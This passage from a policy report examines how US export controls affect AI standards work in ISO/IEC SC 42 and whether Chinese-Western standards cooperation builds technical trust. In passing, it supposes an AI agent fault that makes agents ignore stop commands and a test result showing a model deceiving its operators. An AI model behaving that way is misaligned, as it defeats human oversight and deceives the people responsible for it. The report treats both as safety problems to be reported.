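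| July 2024 | Anyone restricted under the same part of the export rules | The same | To develop, adopt or apply a published standard, or one intended for publication, whether voluntary or compulsory |

BIS's 2020 rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List*, withdrew the previous year's opinion. Oddly, the rule let American engineers share low-level technology with Huawei, the company that had caused the problem, but not with other listed companies at the same meeting. BIS had listed iFlytek and a SenseTime company in October 2019, and both firms had sent people to SC 42's first meeting.

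The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told BIS that the Entity List had particularly affected its members because so many of them work on standards. BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and other industry organisations. All broadly supported the rule, but most said it hadn't removed the uncertainty.

Part of the difficulty was finding out who the participants worked for. BIS (2024) noted that standards bodies generally record which country a proposal comes from but not the participants' employers. SC 42's public records don't show employers either. An American company would have had to check the employer of every Chinese delegate, and keep checking in case BIS listed a new company.

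BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the permission to other listed companies. It also defined a "standards-related activity" instead of defining which organisations qualified. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2023) wrote that BIS had "gone above and beyond". Others were dissatisfied because the rule left out more than 400 companies and organisations that BIS had listed under other provisions since June 2020.

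The 2024 rule closed that gap by taking qualifying releases out of the export regulations. It also dropped the requirement that the standard be voluntary. This matters for AI because engineers can't know in advance whether a legislature will make their standard compulsory.

Work on a standard after its publication also counts as standards activity. Commenters had asked BIS about "plugfests", private events where competitors test whether their unreleased products work together. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agentic AI Foundation that Huawei has joined, reads BIS's response as accepting such events. AI companies might use a plugfest to check whether their agents can pass a task to each other.

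### What is still controlled

The exemption doesn't cover most technology that the United States considers sensitive, such as the design of its most advanced AI chips. Since July 2024, BIS has added some spacecraft technology to the exemption, but nothing comparable for AI. A company also can't use the exemption for a specification it doesn't intend to publish. Even when BIS allows an activity, separate US Treasury sanctions may apply to some organisations.

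These limits leave plenty of room for SC 42's work. A procedure for managing risk or a definition of an unsafe state is unlikely to contain controlled technology. ISO sells its standards and forbids copying, but BIS treats a text as published if anyone who wants it can buy it.

Testing the most capable models could raise harder questions, because the standards exemption has no category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In April 2026 BIS's published export rules still contained a control on the weights of certain AI models, though the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule that introduced this control. Engineers can write a test without exchanging weights, but they might want access to them to check how well the test works.

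The standards provision was unchanged between October 2024 and April 2026, but the rules around it changed. In September 2025 BIS applied Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, then suspended this ownership rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it shouldn't affect releases that qualify for the standards exemption, but companies will have to check many more owners before sharing anything else.

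In November 2026 BIS also tightened its controls on advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The controls target computing power and chip design, not committee work. An American company may therefore be free to discuss a safety test with a Chinese company but need a licence to rent it the chips to run the model.

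### A question in the meeting and a question by email

Suppose an SC 42 working group is drafting a test of how quickly an AI agent obeys a stop command. A Huawei delegate asks an American engineer how the engineer's company measures this. A full answer would describe unpublished software that isn't on the Commerce Control List.

The engineer can answer without a licence because the software is low-level in the legal sense, the answer helps the group write the test, and SC 42 intends to publish the result. Under the 2019 opinion, the same answer would have needed a licence because the meeting is closed and a listed company is present. Even now, the engineer couldn't reveal how a controlled AI chip works to explain the measurement.

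If the delegate sends a private email that evening asking for one more detail so that Huawei can comment on the draft, the exemption should still apply, since it depends on the purpose of the exchange and not on where it happens. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* supports this reading and suggests keeping clear records, such as meeting minutes, to show that the participants meant to publish the standard.

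If the email instead asks how to speed up a Huawei product unrelated to the standard, the engineer needs a licence to send the unpublished details, even if they are the same details the engineer was free to give that afternoon. BIS said in 2022 that the permission did not cover one-on-one discussions unrelated to standards work, and the 2024 rule also requires a standards-related purpose.

A request for help applying the finished standard to a Huawei product is harder to judge. BIS counts "implementing" and "applying" a standard as standards-related activities, but doesn't specify how much product engineering that includes. The engineer would be wise to copy in the working group or call a lawyer. Many engineers would probably not reply, which is legal but doesn't help the standard.

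American controls apply to the technology itself, so they can cover an engineer of any nationality in any country. A German employee in Munich who emails American software to Huawei may need the same licence. China also restricts technology exports, and since 2020 its list has included some speech and recommendation techniques, so the Huawei delegate may also have to be careful about what to say.

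### What Washington wants

The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 aimed to increase American participation in international committees, and BIS cited the strategy as one reason for the 2024 rule. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also seeks American leadership, but is more critical of some of the committees' work. It says that international bodies, including the ITU, have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

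The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, which requires Americans to attend meetings. A month earlier the Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include helping to make the United States dominant in international AI standards.

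In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, but not from the ITU, ISO or IEC. Officials said they wanted to focus on UN standards bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU. But the administration also wants the ITU to do less, and ten months later the American delegation went to the ITU's conference in Doha with its proposal to ban work on AI governance and ethics.

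A president would find it harder to pull American companies out of SC 42, because the government has no seat there. The American member of ISO is ANSI, a private organisation, and the companies pay their own engineers. The government could still discourage the companies from taking part, or tighten the export rules again.

### What Beijing and Brussels want

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan calls for more dialogue between national standards bodies and faster work on standards for safety, industry and ethics, with the ITU, ISO and IEC in leading roles. A leading role for the ITU suits China, which has a strong position there.

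On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help countries coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The 2025 proposal would allow the organisation either to help poorer countries take part in ISO and the ITU or to write or endorse standards itself. If it did only the first, it could strengthen the existing system. If it did the second, China would have more influence there than in SC 42, and Western companies might have no seat.

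A Chinese national plan from 2021 set a target of converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025 and called for more Chinese proposals abroad. A Chinese company gains a lot when a national standard becomes an international one, because it can export a product it has already built for the home market. The national and international texts can't always match, as the guidance on generative AI risks shows.

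The European Union wants to protect its control over the standards that support its own laws. Its 2022 standardisation strategy warned that other countries were becoming more assertive in international bodies, and called for closer coordination among member states and like-minded partners. Under a regulation passed that year, only the national standards bodies of EU and associated European countries can make the main decisions in European standards organisations on standards requested by the European Commission. Foreign companies can still contribute expertise but can't outvote those bodies, and neither the strategy nor the regulation keeps Chinese delegates out of SC 42.

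### Should Western governments limit China's role?

The AI Action Plan makes the political case for limits by complaining about surveillance standards. BIS has relaxed its own rules, but it agrees that adversarial countries coordinate and subsidise their companies' work in standards bodies for their own benefit. If a government directs a company's delegates, other members can't treat those delegates' views as independent technical advice.

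A security concern motivated the original restrictions. When engineers explain how things work, a listed company could learn something useful even if the committee never publishes a standard. BIS still accepts that sharing low-level technology carries some risk, but it concluded in 2022 and again in 2024 that an American retreat from standards work would be more dangerous.

These arguments support limiting particular technologies and paying close attention to particular proposals. They are a weaker case for keeping Chinese companies out of SC 42, where China has one vote, little of the work involves sensitive technology, and there is little evidence of manipulation. Excluding them would also be hard because Huawei's experts get their seats through China's national body, so other countries would have to change ISO's rules or stop attending.

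Most of the opposition to exclusion comes from industry and standards organisations, and BIS has adopted much of their argument. They argue that if American companies stay silent or leave whenever a listed company is present, foreign companies will write a standard that suits their own products, and American manufacturers will have to redesign theirs or lose sales. Alternatively, the listed companies could leave and develop a competing standard, and everyone who sells in both markets would have to meet both.

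*Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the American think tank CSIS, raises the same concern that companies hold back for fear of breaking export rules while Chinese participation grows. It points out that Huawei has more of the patents essential to 5G than any other company. Huawei would still have held those patents under an American ban on talking to it.

One commenter told BIS that large companies on the Entity List find security flaws in hardware and software that others use. The commenter warned that if these companies can't take part in a shared committee, they may keep those findings to themselves while they develop their own standards. The same could happen with failures of AI systems, though the commenter was writing about technology in general.

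Those who made these arguments stood to gain from them, companies through lower compliance costs and standards organisations through more members. BIS based its 2024 rule partly on only nine relevant comments, and the split into rival systems was mostly a prediction. But BIS enforces export controls and was giving up some of its own authority, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another industry submission would be.

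The case against exclusion is therefore stronger for SC 42, but Western governments don't have to welcome every Chinese proposal. They can oppose a surveillance standard in the committee or refuse to adopt it at home, and both are easier if their engineers have read the draft.

### Who has stayed away?

The clearest evidence that the rules kept people away is about Americans. BIS found that uncertainty over listed companies had led American companies to limit their participation in standards work, and that some had stopped sharing information and data. In response to the 2022 rule, one organisation expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present.

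BIS doesn't give the number of companies or name any AI committee, so SC 42 may not have lost any. Its members' comments also date from before the 2024 rule, which was meant to solve the problem. No later count shows whether the companies that held back have returned.

American export rules seem to have limited what Americans say in standards committees more than they have limited Chinese participation. In June 2020, a year after the listing, BIS wrote that Huawei was still taking part in many important standards organisations alongside American companies. China's mirror committee has since added people to SC 42's register of experts, and both countries still send delegates to its plenaries.

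According to BIS, standards bodies also began to see the United States as a less than ideal host because its export controls made meetings there less open. BIS doesn't list any meetings that moved, and the ITU's security group still scheduled sessions in both countries in 2026.

BIS doesn't issue visas, and its review of the comments has no section on them. The review therefore can't show whether visa refusals or delays have kept Chinese engineers from meetings in the United States, or Americans from those in China. A delegate without a visa can still follow an SC 42 plenary online and comment on the text, but misses the informal conversations that happen in person.

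## Does standards work build technical trust between the two sides?

Chinese and Western engineers have worked together on AI standards since 2018, and no public record shows a serious breakdown between them. But no known study has measured whether the work makes them trust each other more. The most direct testimony is from a German participant in a Chinese-German partnership on factory technology, who said that Chinese colleagues had become more open. In mobile phone standards, engineers from both sides kept meeting after the sanctions on Huawei, but inventors in the United States and China became less likely to share a patent as tensions rose.

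Technical trust means justified confidence in the other side's technical competence, candour and reliability in shared work. It doesn't require good relations between the two governments. The hypothesis is that engineers who work together on AI standards gain more of this confidence than similar engineers who don't, and that they rely on it when a safety problem comes up outside the committee.

An Alibaba engineer might find that a fault in a popular software tool makes AI agents ignore stop commands, and suspect that American agents are affected too. The engineer could write to an American colleague from SC 42, who would have to judge whether the finding is correct, whether the email leaves anything out, and whether the engineer will keep the fault private until it is fixed. If the two had never met, the warning might sit in a public inbox with hundreds of others.

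An outsider could look for five signs of such trust, though each can appear for other reasons.

| Sign | What would count | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | The same Chinese and Western experts work together for years | Their employers keep sending them |
| Shared vocabulary | They use the same terms for risks and failures in their own work | Both sides took the terms from an older standard |
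| Candour about methods | They describe unpublished methods and admit failures | The information has little value |
| Concessions | They give up wording that suits their employer after hearing the other side's argument | They traded it for something else, or didn't care |
| Carry-over | They use the relationship to deal with an urgent safety problem | Their governments or employers told them to |

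### Working together in SC 42

Repeated contact is the easiest sign to document. Ding and colleagues recorded that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. It held its thirteenth plenary in Seoul six years later, an average of one every six months. In Seoul, SC 42 thanked 11 convenors by name: Ning Sun of China, two from Japan and eight from Western countries. Convenors often serve for years, so they have had time to learn who prepares properly and keeps promises.

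SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that SC 42's register still listed more than 100 Chinese experts in December 2025. The register doesn't show who attended which meetings, so nobody outside the committee can tell how many Chinese and American experts know each other well.

The closest documented partnership between a Chinese and an American expert is on ISO/IEC 4213, which covers how to measure the performance of AI systems. The 2022 version dealt only with classification (sorting cases into categories). At its Seoul plenary, SC 42 agreed to ballot a broader standard that adds regression (predicting numbers), clustering (finding groups in data) and recommendation, and backed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors. Both names were already on the proposal form, so the two had presumably agreed to work together before the meeting. The project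 has since gone ahead.

Co-editors of a standard have to agree on many details, including how to measure a system's performance. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that labels every payment honest is right 99.9 per cent of the time but catches no fraud, so a standard can't rely on accuracy alone. The editors have to propose other measures and answer the national bodies that want different ones. After two or three years of working together, each editor should know whether the other understands the statistics and finishes work on time.

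A successful partnership between the two editors would be good evidence of their competence and reliability, but much weaker evidence of their candour. The mathematics is already in textbooks, and neither editor has to reveal how well an employer's model performs. SC 42 also doesn't publish the editors' employers, so the partnership may not be between two AI companies.

### What the votes show

The voting record is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. The only objection to any of the 34 resolutions in Seoul was the American one, to the South Korean-edited document on lightweight AI. But 12 of the resolutions just changed a timetable or created or upgraded a link with another organisation. Only four called for a ballot on a new document, and the Americans objected to one of those.

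Western delegates also had few chances to oppose a Chinese editor in Seoul. Meng, who shared the job with an American, was the only Chinese nominee among the editors the plenary backed for 11 projects. The delegates unanimously agreed to let Wanzhong Ma of China represent SC 42 to the subcommittee for user interfaces, which was a small sign of confidence because a liaison has to speak for the whole committee.

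The plenary in October 2024 was less harmonious. Over the two meetings, countries objected to six of the ten requests for a ballot.

People may object more openly when they trust each other, and may stay polite but work against a proposal elsewhere when they don't, so disagreement isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. Knowing whether experts went on to improve a draft after their country lost a vote would be more revealing, but the resolutions don't include that information.

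The best public example of a concession is the unanimous decision to base SC 42's human oversight guidance on TS 8200, the Chinese-edited specification on controllability. Western delegations could have insisted on starting again with a Western text. They may have agreed because they trusted the work, or just because the definitions were already written.

### The meeting in Chengdu

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, met in Chengdu, China, from 10 to 14 November 2025. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), 27 participating members attended, including China, the United States, Russia, Iran and most large European countries. American staff from ANSI managed the meeting.

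The delegates agreed to hold a workshop on intelligent uncrewed systems and to revise the committee's general vocabulary of information technology in 22 parts. They also chose Laura Lindsay to chair JTC 1 from 2027, subject to approval by ISO and IEC.

The meeting is good evidence that the two countries can still work together in a committee during a long dispute over chips and export controls. The agenda covered uncrewed systems, which include drones, so some of the subject matter was sensitive. But ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists only who came and what they decided. The week may have been orderly because the delegates trusted each other or because both sides know the rules.

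### What participants say

No known interview or memoir describes how Chinese and American experts get on in SC 42. The closest testimony comes from Germany, whose standards organisations have worked with China's since 2015 on "Industrie 4.0", the German term for highly automated manufacturing. The Germans and Chinese prepare proposals that both will support in international organisations. They have expert groups on IT security and on AI and predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when a machine will break down.

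In *Cooperation and Contestation*, Fuchs (2024) quotes a German standards expert who said in a July 2020 interview that the Chinese participants had started to "put concepts on the table that they would not otherwise share" because they wanted the German experts' opinion. The expert called this collaboration the most successful of all the international ones, and quite transparent by Chinese standards.

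This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it describes growing openness about unfinished ideas. But it is one person's opinion, from the German side, about a project that person had reason to praise. Fuchs doesn't quote a Chinese participant on whether the Germans became more open too.

*Diffusion of Practice* (Fuchs and Eaton, 2022) explains the partnership differently. Drawing on interviews with participants and close observers, it concludes that China uses the partnership to learn how international standards work is done. China has strong technology companies, but it joined this work late and faced formal and informal barriers. Its experts wanted to learn the rules, overcome language problems and find out which standards already existed. Showing a draft to an experienced German expert is a sensible way to do all three.

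Techtonics' *Practice diffusion*, from a research project at Humboldt University in Berlin, describes Chinese experts first learning the basics, then learning to lead, and finally spreading their own practices abroad to lay the foundations of a system centred on China. If this is right, Chinese experts could become less open once they have less to learn.

The Germans' own motives were to gain access to the Chinese market and to keep China inside the international organisations. A representative of a European standards organisation told Fuchs that it was important to keep the system attractive so that China wouldn't set up its own.

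Self-interest doesn't rule out trust, since most colleagues start working together for mutual gain and some come to rely on each other. The partnership has also lasted. SESEC reported more than 140 participants at its commission's twelfth annual meeting, held in Bonn in October 2024, and the commission met again in Qingdao in 2025, according to DKE's *SGSCC 2025 in Qingdao, China* (2026). SESEC also reported that, at one of the partnership's meetings, an expert from CAICT and a German colleague presented a joint roadmap on industrial networks, and CESI gave a briefing on large AI models for manufacturing.

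In an interview with DIN, SESEC's director Betty Xu named mutual trust between Europe and China as an ultimate goal of the work, along with fewer trade barriers. She was describing the work's purpose, which isn't evidence that it has succeeded.

Germany is an easier partner for China than the United States. German companies sell machines to Chinese factories and aren't leading developers of the most capable AI, so both sides risk less by talking. An American engineer who saw the unfinished concepts shared in such talks might work for a direct competitor.

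### Are the right people in the room?

Delegates who trust each other may still lack the expertise to deal with a dangerous AI system. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with government AI safety institutes. However, Fort is describing the national standards bodies, which cover every kind of product. Some of the engineers those bodies appoint from companies and universities know their subject very well.

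A standards specialist who isn't a safety researcher could also help by knowing whom to contact. If the American who receives the email about stop commands works in a standards department, the best response is to forward it to the team that builds the agents. This works only if that team takes the standards department seriously.

Experts may not be free to say what they think, even though SC 42's rules have them act in a personal capacity in working groups. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024) points out that standards reflect the values of the people, organisations and countries that negotiate them, although engineers often describe standards as apolitical. The four researchers wrote the guide for Indo-Pacific governments with Australian government funding, so they were encouraging officials to take more interest in the committees.

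Delegates who represent a country can still earn trust. If a Chinese delegate warns that Beijing won't accept a clause and this turns out to be true, the other delegates learn that the person's information is reliable. They would stop trusting someone who regularly invented objections to delay a decision.

About half the people at an SC 42 plenary attend online, which gives them fewer chances to talk privately. Around 125 still attend in person, and the working groups are smaller and meet repeatedly. SC 42 doesn't publish attendance by country and format, so most of the Chinese or American experts may be attending online.

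Companies are likely to hold back the information that matters most. Engineers can discuss a definition of "robustness" without risk, but an unpublished test result showing that a model deceives its operators could embarrass the company, help a competitor or, in some cases, fall under export controls. Exchanging harmless information, even for years, is therefore weak evidence of how people would handle a damaging finding.

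Some failures affect everyone who uses the same tools, so each company gains if the others report them. A common format for incident reports, which SC 42 has only begun to work on, could let a company describe such a failure without explaining how its model works. Engineers on each side would still have to believe that the other side reports its failures.

Companies may also agree because they want the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Huawei of all promoting permissive standards for the EU's AI Act. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and based its report on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in the European work. If the report is right, Huawei and Microsoft engineers could support each other's wording for years without trusting each other, because both employers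 prefer light rules. The resulting standards could be bad for safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek appear to be absent from the committees, which is a harder problem to solve. A good relationship between engineers at Huawei and IBM is of little use if a dangerous model belongs to a company that neither knows well.

Google and Alibaba both build leading models and have people involved in SC 42's work, which could provide a useful connection between the two companies. For that to work, Google's standards staff would have to be in touch with the researchers at Google DeepMind, and Alibaba Cloud's drafters with the engineers who train Qwen. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such a connection to pass on a safety warning, though companies would have good reasons not to disclose it.

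### Mobile phone standards after the sanctions on Huawei

Mobile phone standards show what can happen to technical cooperation after a political break. The main committees belong to 3GPP, which writes the specifications for 5G. In June 2019, shortly after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, 3GPP issued a statement on dealing with listed companies. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, reports that 3GPP reversed its position after its members objected, as the IEEE did with its restrictions on Huawei staff.

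Huawei remained very active in standards work. Baron and Kanevskaia found that it had become the largest source of attendees in 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that writes Wi-Fi standards. No company had led all three before. By March 2023, Huawei had submitted 43,753 contributions to 5G standards, of which 3GPP had approved 15,266, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023). This put Huawei at the top of the ranking.

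People at the time explained the continued contact by self-interest, which does not require trust. When the United States relaxed its rules for standards work in June 2020, the analyst Edison Lee told the South China Morning Post that it was "not a friendly gesture". Lee thought Washington had realised that it was too late and too expensive for any country to develop its own 5G standard. The U.S. Department of Commerce said it wanted American companies to keep contributing despite Huawei's "pervasive participation".

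The sanctions also seem to have changed who worked with whom. Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracked the proposals of 67 other companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP. A company gained influence if it had the technical ability to replace one of the separated sides or could carry information between them. American and Chinese engineers could therefore attend the same meeting but depend more on others to connect them.

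Many countries in SC 42 could act as intermediaries. If an American company's lawyers discourage private emails to Huawei, a German or Korean convenor may be able to pass on a question. Information would still get through, but each side would learn more about the convenor's reliability than about the other side's.

Patents are one indication of whether cooperation extended beyond the meetings. Koski (2026), in *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, analysed 106,117 patent applications that 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8.5 per cent named inventors in both the United States and China. Koski estimates that a typical increase in geopolitical fragmentation (one standard deviation) made such an application 2.1 percentage points less likely, about a quarter of the average rate.

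Most joint invention between the two sides probably took place inside multinational companies. Chinese and Western companies rarely applied for patents together. The share of joint applications never reached 2 per cent, and it fell further after the mid-2010s. Years of meetings in 3GPP evidently didn't lead the companies to share ownership of many inventions, even before the sanctions.

This counts against the idea that trust built in a committee spreads easily to other work. But a joint patent is a demanding test of trust, because the two companies have to share property as well as information. An engineer who would never share a patent with Huawei might still warn a Huawei colleague about a security flaw. Koski also doesn't compare engineers who attended 3GPP with engineers who didn't, so cooperation might have fallen even faster without the meetings.

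### Standards work during the Cold War

Western and Soviet engineers worked together in ISO throughout the Cold War, as JoAnne Yates of MIT and Craig Murphy of Wellesley College describe in their history of standards, *Engineering Rules*. In Eastwood's *Engineering standards have long supported the world economy. But future challenges abound*, Yates explains that ISO's founders deliberately tried to keep the Soviet Union in the organisation because they believed standards should transcend politics. ISO held several meetings behind the Iron Curtain and made Russian an official language, though the Soviet Union had to pay for the translations.

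ISO's experience is strong evidence that a standards organisation can survive decades of hostility between its members' governments, but much weaker evidence that the work made anyone safer. Yates told MIT News that some early advocates of standards expected their work to bring world peace, but two world wars followed the founding of the IEC and its national counterparts.

Cold War standards work is an imperfect comparison for AI. Soviet manufacturers rarely competed with Western ones for the same customers, so a Western engineer in 1965 could explain a screw thread to a Soviet colleague without worrying about losing business. Alibaba and Google, by contrast, both sell AI services to companies around the world. But Chinese and American AI companies also use much of the same software, so they have more faults in common and more reason to warn each other.

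The people who attend have changed as well. Yates says that companies used to send senior engineers and executives with the knowledge and authority to compromise. That was still true in the 1960s and 1970s, when ISO negotiated the standard shipping container. Companies now nominate more junior employees, who are less likely to feel authorized to compromise. A junior employee may get on well with a Chinese colleague but have no authority to share a test result.

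### Using standards as a bridge

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a researcher at Oxford, made an early case for using standards to build trust between AI developers. He argues that standards organisations give opponents a place to reconcile their views, and that a first agreement makes later ones easier. He cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol. AI developers might similarly agree on a shared method of measuring performance before they agree on limits.

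Cihon also describes a way to build trust between people who never meet. If a laboratory publicly commits to a particular standard, its competitors learn something about its safety practices without seeing its models. Cihon calls this "partial openness". Full openness about advanced AI could be dangerous, because others might copy a harmful system.

This would suit companies such as Anthropic, because a competitor in Beijing can take its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account without meeting its engineers. But the certificate covers Anthropic's procedures, not how its models behave, so the idea depends on more specific standards and on auditors both sides trust.

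The ozone example has a similar weakness. Governments signed the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, while a company can stop following a voluntary standard at any time. Cihon acknowledges that market forces alone won't get companies to adopt standards for fundamental research. Cihon also said in 2019 that leading AI laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from standards work, and most of them still don't take part.

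Fort proposes that government AI safety institutes write the standards, because they test advanced models and employ people who understand them. Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. One group, the "Seoul signatories", is the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI in Seoul in 2024, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
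|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| All of SC 42's members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work internally |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements. Fort expects the American-Chinese group to be faster than SC 42 because it would be small and both countries know the technology. The group would probably meet in private, which might make the talks franker but would shut out most companies, charities and poorer countries.

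Incident plans are a sensible place to start. The two sides could agree on whom to contact, how quickly to reply and what a warning has to include, without revealing how anyone trains a model. They could then hold a drill. If an American institute sent a practice alert and a Chinese one answered within the agreed time, the Americans would have some evidence that their counterpart is reliable.

Finding a Chinese partner should be possible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reported that China had no official safety institute at the time, but cited research identifying five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. One of them, CAICT, already leads ITU work on testing AI models. The American side has become less suitable since Fort wrote, because the US government has given its renamed safety institute a more competitive role.

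Trust would become much more important if governments ever signed an agreement on advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues explain that an institute may be able to get full access only to models from its own country. China would then have to accept American test results for American models, and vice versa. A common test method would help each side understand the other's report, but it wouldn't prove that the testers had reported everything they found.

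### How researchers could measure trust

To test whether standards work builds trust, researchers should survey engineers shortly before they join a working group, along with colleagues in similar jobs who aren't joining, and question both groups again two years later. Surveying only SC 42's current experts wouldn't be enough, because engineers who distrust the other side may never join or may leave early. Those who remain could be unusually trusting even if the work had no effect on them.

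Researchers should ask participants about particular decisions, such as whether they would accept a test result from the other side without repeating the test, whom they would contact there about a serious fault, and whether they would expect that person to warn them. Researchers should also check whether this confidence is justified, for instance by finding out whether the people named delivered their drafts on time and whether other laboratories could reproduce their results.

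With SC 42's permission, researchers could study the comments on its drafts too. They could count how often Chinese and Western experts accept each other's criticism and check whether this becomes more common after several meetings. They would have to account for the quality of the comments, since a good editor corrects an obvious error no matter who points it out. Chen's work on 3GPP shows that researchers can follow companies' proposals through hundreds of meetings.

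An exercise could test whether these relationships help in an emergency. Researchers would give Chinese and Western engineers an invented fault in an AI agent and let them decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Some of the engineers would have worked with people on the other side, and others would not. Because the fault and the data would be fictional, company lawyers should have less reason to object.

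A study of newcomers' trust would struggle to find enough participants. China's mirror committee recruited only 23 experts for SC 42's register in 2024. With 23 newcomers and 23 comparable colleagues, a study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the average newcomer became more trusting than about 80 per cent of the comparison group. With 100 people in each group, that threshold would fall to about 65 per cent. To reach that size, researchers would need to recruit for several years or include participants from the ITU and the IEEE.

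Participants might also answer the survey the way their employers or governments want, so the exercise is more valuable than the survey. If, after two years, newcomers could name more people on the other side but warned them no sooner than strangers did, the committees would have given the newcomers contacts without making them more willing to use those contacts.
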